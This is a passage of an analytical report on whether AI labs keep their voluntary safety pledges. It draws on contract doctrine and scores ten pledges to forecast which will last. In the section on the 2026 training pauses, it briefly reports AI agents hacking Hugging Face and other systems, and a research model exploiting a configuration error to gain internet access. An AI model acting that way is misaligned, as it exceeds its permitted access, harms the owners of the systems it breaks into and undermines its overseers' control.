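None of these doctrines excuses a change of heart. UNIDROIT says that a loss of value must be objectively measurable, and that "a mere change in the personal opinion" of the party receiving the performance is irrelevant. A present-biased lab would therefore have no excuse, and neither would a new chief executive who cares less about safety than the last one did.

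### What a lab still owes after a justified breach

Philosophers have also considered the unstated conditions of a promise. Seneca wrote in *On Benefits* that he would go out to dinner because he had promised to, even if it was cold, but not if it was snowing. Thomas Aquinas later cited him to argue that someone who breaks a promise after circumstances have changed is neither a liar nor faithless, because they made the promise on the assumption that circumstances would stay the same.

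It is hard to tell which conditions a promise contained. Seneca's host might have thought that a little snow didn't matter. It helps to apply Blackburn's test and consider what both sides would have said if someone had raised the matter at the time. Suppose a recruit had asked in 2023, "Will you still pause if your rivals don't?" If the lab would have said no, and she would have taken the job anyway, the condition was probably part of the promise. If she would have gone elsewhere, the lab can't add it afterwards.

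Even when a lab is right to break its pledge, people may have lost something by relying on it. *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (Fuller and Perdue, 1936) distinguishes between putting someone where she would be if the promise had been kept and putting her where she would be if it had never been made. Suppose a recruit joined a lab because of its pledge to pause, turning down a job that paid $50,000 a year more, and the lab drops the pledge after two years. Putting her where she would be without the pledge would take $100,000. Putting her where she would be if the lab had kept it is harder, because no payment can give her the pause she was promised.

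W. D. Ross explained in *The Right and the Good* (1930) why you still owe someone something when you were right to break your promise to them. If you miss an appointment to help the victims of an accident, you have done what you should. But your duty to keep the promise remained even though it was outweighed, so you still owe it to the person you kept waiting to make it up to them somehow.

A lab that breaks a pledge should at least warn people before the change takes effect, say plainly which promise it is dropping and why, and repair what it can. A lab that skips these steps has done something wrong even if its reasons for the change were excellent.

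### Two reversals judged by the same questions

Anthropic removed the pause from its RSP in 2026, and OpenAI removed its profit cap in 2025. The table gives what seem to be the strongest arguments on each side about these two reversals.

| Question | RSP pause: best excuse | RSP pause: best reply | Profit cap: best excuse | Profit cap: best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it foreseeable? | Few people in 2023 expected the US government to turn against AI regulation | Anthropic knew that rivals would advance and that it might not manage the later safeguards alone | In 2019, one project looked likely to dominate | OpenAI expected to need billions, and Google already owned DeepMind |
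| Did the lab cause it? | Anthropic argued for regulation, and rivals would have advanced anyway | Its own models helped speed up the race | Rivals gave investors somewhere else to put their money | OpenAI took money that investors could reclaim if it didn't restructure |
| Who took the risk? | The policy had an emergency exception and was meant to evolve | A promise to pause when unready is made for a lab that is unready | The nonprofit gave up profits that might never have come | The cap mattered only if profits became enormous |
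| Impossible or dearer? | One company may be unable to provide some safeguards | It could still pause | OpenAI might not have raised enough money | It could have raised less and grown more slowly |
| Was it the least departure? | Anthropic kept a conditional delay and added Risk Reports | It could have kept the pause and let an outsider judge exceptions | The nonprofit got about 26 percent of the company | OpenAI could have lifted the cap for new investors only |

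Stronger rivals are a poor excuse for Anthropic. Several companies were already racing to build better models in September 2023, and METR's advice that month on how to write such policies included an escape clause in case competitors acted recklessly.

The political change is more arguable as an excuse. The White House had just obtained voluntary commitments from the labs. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. A lab could reasonably have expected more regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Anthropic later cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for the rewrite.

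But a presidential election was due within fourteen months of the first RSP, and anyone could see that it might change policy. Hungary lost its case even after a far larger upheaval. Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that it had recognized from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it had hoped to coordinate with governments by then. This account is honest, but it weakens the excuse, because it shows that Anthropic knew of the risk when it made the pledge and accepted it.

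Anthropic could reply that government action was the foundation of its promise, like the processions in Krell v Henry. That argument works only if the people relying on the promise saw it the same way. Some probably did, since Hubinger and Karnofsky had both seen such policies partly as a step toward regulation. A recruit who joined because Anthropic had promised to pause is more like the cabman at Epsom, who had nothing to do with his passenger's reasons for the trip.

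The question of impossibility counts more clearly against Anthropic, which had promised to have adequate safeguards or pause. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American law, someone who may perform in either of two ways must use the other if one becomes impracticable. RAND's finding that no company can yet stop the best state-backed thieves is therefore a reason to pause under the old policy, not an excuse to drop the pause.

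Karnofsky's better argument is that pausing alone would have done little good and might have done harm. If he is right, Anthropic was justified in breaking its pledge, as Ross's promisor was, because something more important outweighed the promise. But it wasn't excused, so it still owed notice, explanation and repair.

Anthropic handled the change unevenly. It revised the promise openly before its models reached the next thresholds, instead of breaking it later, which fits UNIDROIT's preference for prompt requests to renegotiate. It also explained its reasons at length. But the announcement never mentions the pause, so readers who didn't know the old policy wouldn't learn that Anthropic had dropped its best-known commitment. Anthropic also spent a year on the rewrite, which was long enough to warn people. The Risk Reports benefit the public, but they do little for employees who chose their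 jobs because of the pause. Anthropic could have let those employees leave with the shares they would have earned that year.

OpenAI has the weaker excuse for removing its cap. Its funding deadlines made the cap much harder to keep, but it had agreed to those deadlines itself. An unexpected rise in the value of Beryl Buck's gift didn't free her trustees from its terms, and OpenAI's cap was written specifically for extraordinary profits. The investors of 2019 had also already put in their money on capped terms, so OpenAI didn't need to offer them more to get it. Its best defense is that a company with two classes of investor would have been harder to finance, and that the earlier investors could have used their rights to block a restructuring.

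However, OpenAI's process for making the change was better than its justification. Altman explained the plan to employees five months before the company completed it, two attorneys general had a chance to object, and the nonprofit received a large stake. This was closer to a renegotiation than anything that happened to the RSP. A strict judge would probably excuse neither reversal, but would find that OpenAI had done more to compensate the body it had made its promise to.

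### Writing the excuse into the pledge

A lab can avoid much of this argument by deciding in advance what would release it from a pledge. Businesses have done this for decades by putting hardship clauses in their contracts. The CISG Advisory Council, a group of experts on international sales law, notes that the International Chamber of Commerce published model hardship clauses in 1985, 2003 and 2020. According to Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial law, a hardship clause will usually allow arbitrators to adapt the contract's terms.

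A clause that adjusts a promise to changed circumstances can make the promise stronger. Hungary lost its case partly because its treaty already had a way to deal with new environmental knowledge. Similarly, under the UNIDROIT Principles, a party can't demand renegotiation over an event if its contract already adjusts the price for that event. A lab could, for example, promise to spend 2 percent of its revenue on outside testing. Its spending would then rise as it grew, and it could hardly cite its own growth as a reason to stop.

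The lab in the year-by-year example could publish its forecast of the test's cost and add terms like these:

- It may ask for release if a government forbids the test, if no qualified tester will do the work, or if the cost is more than three times the forecast. A rival's launch, a funding deadline or a fall in the share price doesn't count.
- It must ask 60 days before the test is due, publish its evidence and keep preparing for the test while it waits.
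- Three named outsiders with no financial interest in the lab decide within 30 days. They may grant only the smallest change that solves the problem, and for no more than a year.
- If they don't answer, the pledge stands.

Under these terms, the founder couldn't skip the year 6 test, because its cost of 160 was exactly what she had forecast, and only a cost above 480 would excuse her. If she thinks that is too strict, the time to choose a lower multiple or an end date is year 0, when no one would suspect her motives.

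The panel would sometimes be wrong, and 30 days is too long in an emergency. For instance, sending a powerful new model to a tester whose computers had been hacked could be dangerous. The lab could keep the right to suspend the pledge on its own for 14 days, once a year, as long as it announces the suspension and asks the panel to review it. The panel would also need to see confidential forecasts and test results, so the lab should settle the terms of access when it signs.

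A lab that won't give outsiders the final say could ask them to publish an opinion before it changes the pledge. If it disagreed, it would have to explain why it was overruling judges of its own choosing. Whether the panel's opinion is binding or advisory, the pledge should state who fills vacancies, because a lab that appoints the replacements could eventually pick all three members.

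## Predicting which pledges survive

A panel that rules on excuses fixes only one weakness in a pledge. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a pledge has to weigh all its weaknesses together, preferably before it becomes hard to keep. A scoring sheet is a crude way to do this, but it produces a prediction that can be checked against what happens later.

### Eight checks

A pledge gets 2, 1 or 0 points on each check, with 1 point for cases in between. The highest possible total is 16.

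| Check | 2 points | 0 points | Why it should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost when the test comes | Small beside the lab's revenue | Threatens its funding or market position | Even an unbiased lab drops a pledge that costs more than it brings |
| Trigger | Outsiders could agree today whether it has arrived | The lab decides | A vague trigger lets a lab carry on without admitting a breach |
| Promisee | An outsider who would lose from release and can refuse it | Nobody | With no promisee, the lab has nobody to persuade or compensate |
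| Editing | Needs an outsider's consent | The lab alone | A lab that can rewrite the text never faces the penalty |
| Penalty | Bigger than the gain from a breach | Embarrassment | It can tip the decision on the day |
| Decision-makers | The people who promised still decide | Others have replaced them | Successors may never have wanted the pledge |
| Rivals | Cost and purpose stay the same whatever rivals do | The terms or the purpose depend on rivals | A strong rival can make the pledge costly or pointless |
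| Public checking | Anyone can see a breach | Only the lab can | A hidden breach brings no penalty |

All eight checks count equally because there are too few cases to estimate better weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) that equal weights often predict about as well as fitted ones, and better than experts' overall impressions.

Adding points hides some interactions. In year 5 of the year-by-year example, the lab gains 23 by skipping the test, so a penalty of 38 should stop it. But if outsiders detect only half of all breaches, the expected penalty is 19 and the lab skips the test. A strong penalty may not make up for poor checking, even though the sheet weights their points equally.

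### What three large assessments measured

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

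The average company scored 53 percent on the questions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 percent, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) The next worst score was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies did best on labelling AI-made images and sound, at 92 percent, though half of them made no such models and most of those passed automatically.

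Some of these results fit the idea that companies are more likely to keep pledges that demand little of them. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. But the low security score may partly reflect sensible secrecy. A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof, and the companies had never promised to publish any, except under the commitment on public reporting. We also can't tell from the study what the companies would have done without the commitments.

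*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded companies' promises rather than their conduct. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best of the 12 frameworks' clauses for each criterion would have scored 51 percent.

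Those grades are limited because a company can write a good framework and ignore it, or have better practices than it publishes. The scores also depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both frameworks became less specific. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers some documents. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024, and changed this to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". But it also extended its framework to new risks, such as manipulation.

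A high score didn't predict that a promise would last. Stelling and her colleagues gave their top score to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's RSP, and nine months later Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether pledges survive. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence from the institute on 37 indicators, collected up to June 3, 2026. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale where an A is 4. Anthropic got 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

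The finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause also comes from this panel. Only five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, so four of those five had weakened their pledges. The experts chose their own weights, and four companies didn't answer the institute's survey. As Axios pointed out, the institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and several panelists share its concerns. That matters more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which readers can check against the old and new texts.

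None of these studies gives a survival rate. To get one, researchers would have to list every pledge in force on some date, follow them all, and count separately those that never required a sacrifice. Suppose labs make 20 pledges, eight come to require a sacrifice, and the labs drop six of those eight. The survival rate is then 70% for all pledges and 25% for those that required a sacrifice.

### Google's pledge not to build weapons

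In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analyzed drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts. The principles ruled out surveillance that violated international norms and, according to Data Center Dynamics, weapons and anything else built mainly to hurt people. Google said at the time that it would keep working with the military in other areas.

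Google removed the list on February 4, 2025, a few weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In its new principles, Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In the accompanying post, quoted in Fortune (2025), Hassabis and James Manyika described a global competition for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the post never directly mentioned what Google had removed.

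Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, and keeping it longer would probably not have cost the company much. In December 2022 the Pentagon picked Google as one of four suppliers for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion through 2028. An even quarter of that would be about $400 million a year, a little over 0.1 percent of its parent company's 2024 revenue, and the pledge ruled out only part of such work. Google may have expected the defense market to grow a great deal, or wanted good relations with the new administration.

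Present bias explains little here, since Google dropped the rule for good instead of making one exception. Google's stated reason concerns rivals, but the United States and China were already competing over AI in 2018, and the pledge made no exception for that. The pressures for and against the rule had clearly changed. The staff protest that produced the pledge had faded, and the 2024 letter against military contracts drew only about 200 signatures. Other labs were also loosening their rules. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

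### Meta's commitment to open models

Meta spent years releasing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, committed the company to this approach in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He explained that it cost Meta little. Unlike OpenAI, Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away didn't undercut its revenue.

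A year later, in a letter about superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The company told reporters that its position hadn't changed and that it had always kept some models to itself. An April 2024 interview partly supports this, since Zuckerberg said then that Meta would hold back a model if releasing it seemed irresponsible. But a reader of the 2024 letter would have expected Meta to release its models openly as a rule, and after the 2025 letter Meta was deciding separately for each model.

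Safety could explain Meta's shift away from open release, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Money could also explain it, because by the summer of 2025 Meta was offering enormous pay packages to recruit researchers, and open release would have given their results to competitors. Both are reasons to withhold weights, so we can't tell from the change itself which mattered more.

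People also disagree about whether this pledge deserved to survive. Mistral, which still publishes its weights, told Axios that a few companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe is itself a risk. The scoring sheet predicts only whether a pledge will last, not whether people will be safer if it does.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic sold to the American military but would not let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. Anthropic refused in February 2026 and lost a $200 million contract. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

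The courts have disagreed about that label. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington, which doesn't hear appeals from California, sided with the Pentagon (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

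The $200 million contract was a small loss. Anthropic told investors that by the end of July its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $200 million every 27 hours. The blacklist could cost far more, because companies that work for the Pentagon may avoid Claude too. Anthropic also couldn't know in February how far the government would go.

Anthropic's two limits are narrow, which made them easier to keep. Amodei conceded in June that he didn't know how the military had used Claude in connection with a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children in Iran. He maintained that this use didn't violate the limits because a human had made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" but credited it for holding to the two limits. Anthropic had therefore kept a small part of what was once a much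 broader ban, under more pressure than Google faced.

### The training pauses of 2026

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) reported the same.

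OpenAI gave two reasons. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and on August 7 it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Preparedness Framework's critical level for hacking ability. It admitted that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

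OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training came at a bad time for the company. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, cites press reports that its revenue had grown 18 percent between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that it trailed Anthropic. Altman said new models would still arrive soon but the pause would affect later ones.

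OpenAI had promised in its framework to stop developing a model that reached the critical level. It only partly kept that promise, letting some Astra training continue where it judged the security good enough. Outsiders can't check that judgement. Liu also mentions online commenters who suspected marketing, or a cover for a training run that had gone badly.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), though it is unclear whether that included the largest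 run.

These pauses complicate the finding by the Future of Life Institute's panel, based on evidence from before June 3, that both companies had backed away from promising to pause. Within three months, both had paused, and no pledge required Anthropic to do so.

### Ten pledges scored

The scores below are this report's own judgement. They describe each pledge when it came under pressure, or today if it hasn't yet.

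| Pledge | Cost | Trigger | Promisee | Editing | Penalty | People | Rivals | Checking | Total | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement with California, 2025 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 | In force, with some terms in doubt |
| OpenAI's promise to the White House to test models, 2023 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Kept, at least through 2024 |
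| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Removed, with compensation |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Removed |
| Meta's open models, 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Loosened |
| Anthropic's military limits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Kept under pressure |
| OpenAI's promise to stop at the critical level, 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Partly kept |
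| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Removed |
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Not delivered, by press accounts |
| OpenAI's promise to stop and assist, 2018 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Never tested |

If a total of 8 or more predicts survival, the sheet correctly predicts the outcome of six of the nine pledges that have come under pressure. It is wrong about the profit cap and Anthropic's military limits, and its prediction for OpenAI's partial stop is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

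The whole sheet predicted six outcomes correctly, which is a weak result. Predicting that every pledge would weaken would have been right five times, and predicting that only the least demanding pledge would survive would have been right six times. The column for people doesn't help, because the same leaders were usually in charge whether or not the pledge lasted.

The prediction about the profit cap was wrong. The nonprofit's claim and the two attorneys general didn't save the cap, but they did get the nonprofit a stake in the company. Nobody got anything in return when Google and Anthropic removed pledges that had no outside promisee. So the checks on promisees and editing may predict the terms on which a pledge ends better than they predict whether it ends.

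### Why labs kept some soft pledges

Anthropic's limits on military use are the clearest exception. Anthropic could have changed them at any time, and the only outsider with a say in the contract wanted them removed. A present-biased company would have given in, because the loss was immediate and most of the benefit would come later.

One explanation is that people will accept losses to avoid acting against their idea of who they are, as the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton argued in *Economics and Identity* (2000). Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over how to develop AI safely, so giving in to the Pentagon might have felt like betraying the reason they started the company. But identity can't fully explain which pledges survive, because the same founders dropped the promise to pause within days of refusing the Pentagon, and that promise was at least as central to the company's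 identity.

The two decisions are useful to compare because the same people made them in the same week. Keeping the promise to pause might have meant stopping for years while rivals carried on, whereas keeping the military limits meant losing a contract and risking a blacklist. The Pentagon had also publicly asked for a yes or no, so Anthropic couldn't have quietly given way on the limits. It could, however, change the pause promise in a long policy document and call the change an improvement. This suggests that labs hold out longest when they can bear the consequences and giving in would be obvious.

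Staff pressure may also help a pledge survive. A lab whose researchers can easily find jobs elsewhere risks losing them if it breaks a pledge, even if no document sets a penalty. For the imaginary lab in year 5, the threat of resignations worth more than 23 would make it run the test. Google's history fits this, since it made its weapons pledge when thousands of employees were protesting and dropped it when far fewer were. Nolan reports that some people in the industry also credited the summer's pauses to the employees' open letter. But the hacking incidents happened at about the same time, so the letter may have added little.

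Commercial reputation may matter too. Nolan observes that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be competing to look the most careful about safety while they prepared to sell shares. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem, including lawsuits and nervous customers. A pause then costs less than it appears to, because carrying on is costly too. Anthropic's sales kept growing after it refused the Pentagon, which shows that the company could afford to refuse, but not that refusing attracted customers.

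If reputation and staff explain these cases, they do protect pledges, but unreliably. The protection is strongest just after an incident, when attention is highest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

### How far to trust the scores

Ten pledges is a small sample, and six of them come from OpenAI. If OpenAI's leaders are unusually willing to revise their promises, or if critics are unusually likely to notice when they do, the table reflects that as much as it reflects how pledges fare in general.

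Hindsight is a bigger problem. Anthropic's military limits scored 1 for cost, but if Anthropic had given in, the threat of a blacklist would probably have seemed a good reason to score them 0. Even without hindsight, raters disagree. Wang and her co-authors initially differed on about a quarter of their answers, even though they were only choosing between yes and no. At that rate, a second rater would give different scores for around 20 of the 80 in the table. A fairer test would use raters who had read the pledges but didn't know their outcomes.

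The cases are also skewed toward broken promises, because reporters write about those more. Suppose labs make 100 pledges and keep 80. If the press covers half of the broken ones and 5 percent of the kept ones, readers will hear of ten broken pledges and four kept ones. Labs will seem to break 71 percent of their promises, when the true figure is 20 percent. Dull pledges that labs honor every month, such as publishing test results with a new model, are badly underrepresented here.

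### A forecast for the end of 2027

The sheet is more useful for a pledge whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in its research. The wait scores 6:

- **One point each for cost, trigger, rivals and checking.** The wait costs little now but will cost more if new models speed up research. Anthropic decides which models count. Rivals don't have to wait. Embedded evaluators could see a breach, but the public couldn't.
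- **Two points for people.** Anthropic's founders still control the company.
- **Nothing for promisee, editing or penalty.** The wait is an experiment that Anthropic can end alone.

Labs weakened four of eight pledges in the table between January 2025 and early December 2026. This count excludes the computing pledge, which had already failed, and the testing promise, whose later record is unclear. The eight pledges were in force for a combined total of about nine years during that period. If that rate continues, a rough starting estimate is that the chance of a lab weakening a given pledge within 13 months is about 37 percent.

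That figure is probably too high for pledges in general, because the table overrepresents famous failures. This pledge may warrant a higher figure, because the burden of keeping it is likely to grow quickly and ending an experiment is less embarrassing than breaking a promise. But Amodei has said publicly that 60 to 90 days would be better, and retreating from 14 days so soon after selling shares would look bad.

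The forecast, made on December 5, 2026, is a 45 percent chance that Anthropic will weaken the wait by December 31, 2027. The wait counts as weakened if Anthropic shortens, suspends or ends it, or if the company or an outside evaluator reports that researchers used such a model before the wait ended. It doesn't count as weakened if a law or an industry agreement replaces it with a wait at least as long. If Anthropic doesn't finish training a frontier model before that date, the forecast is void because the pledge will not have been tested.

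Anthropic could easily improve the pledge's odds of surviving by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to any shorter wait. The pledge would then gain two points for its promisee and two for editing, for a total of 10, and a 25 percent chance of weakening would be a more sensible forecast.
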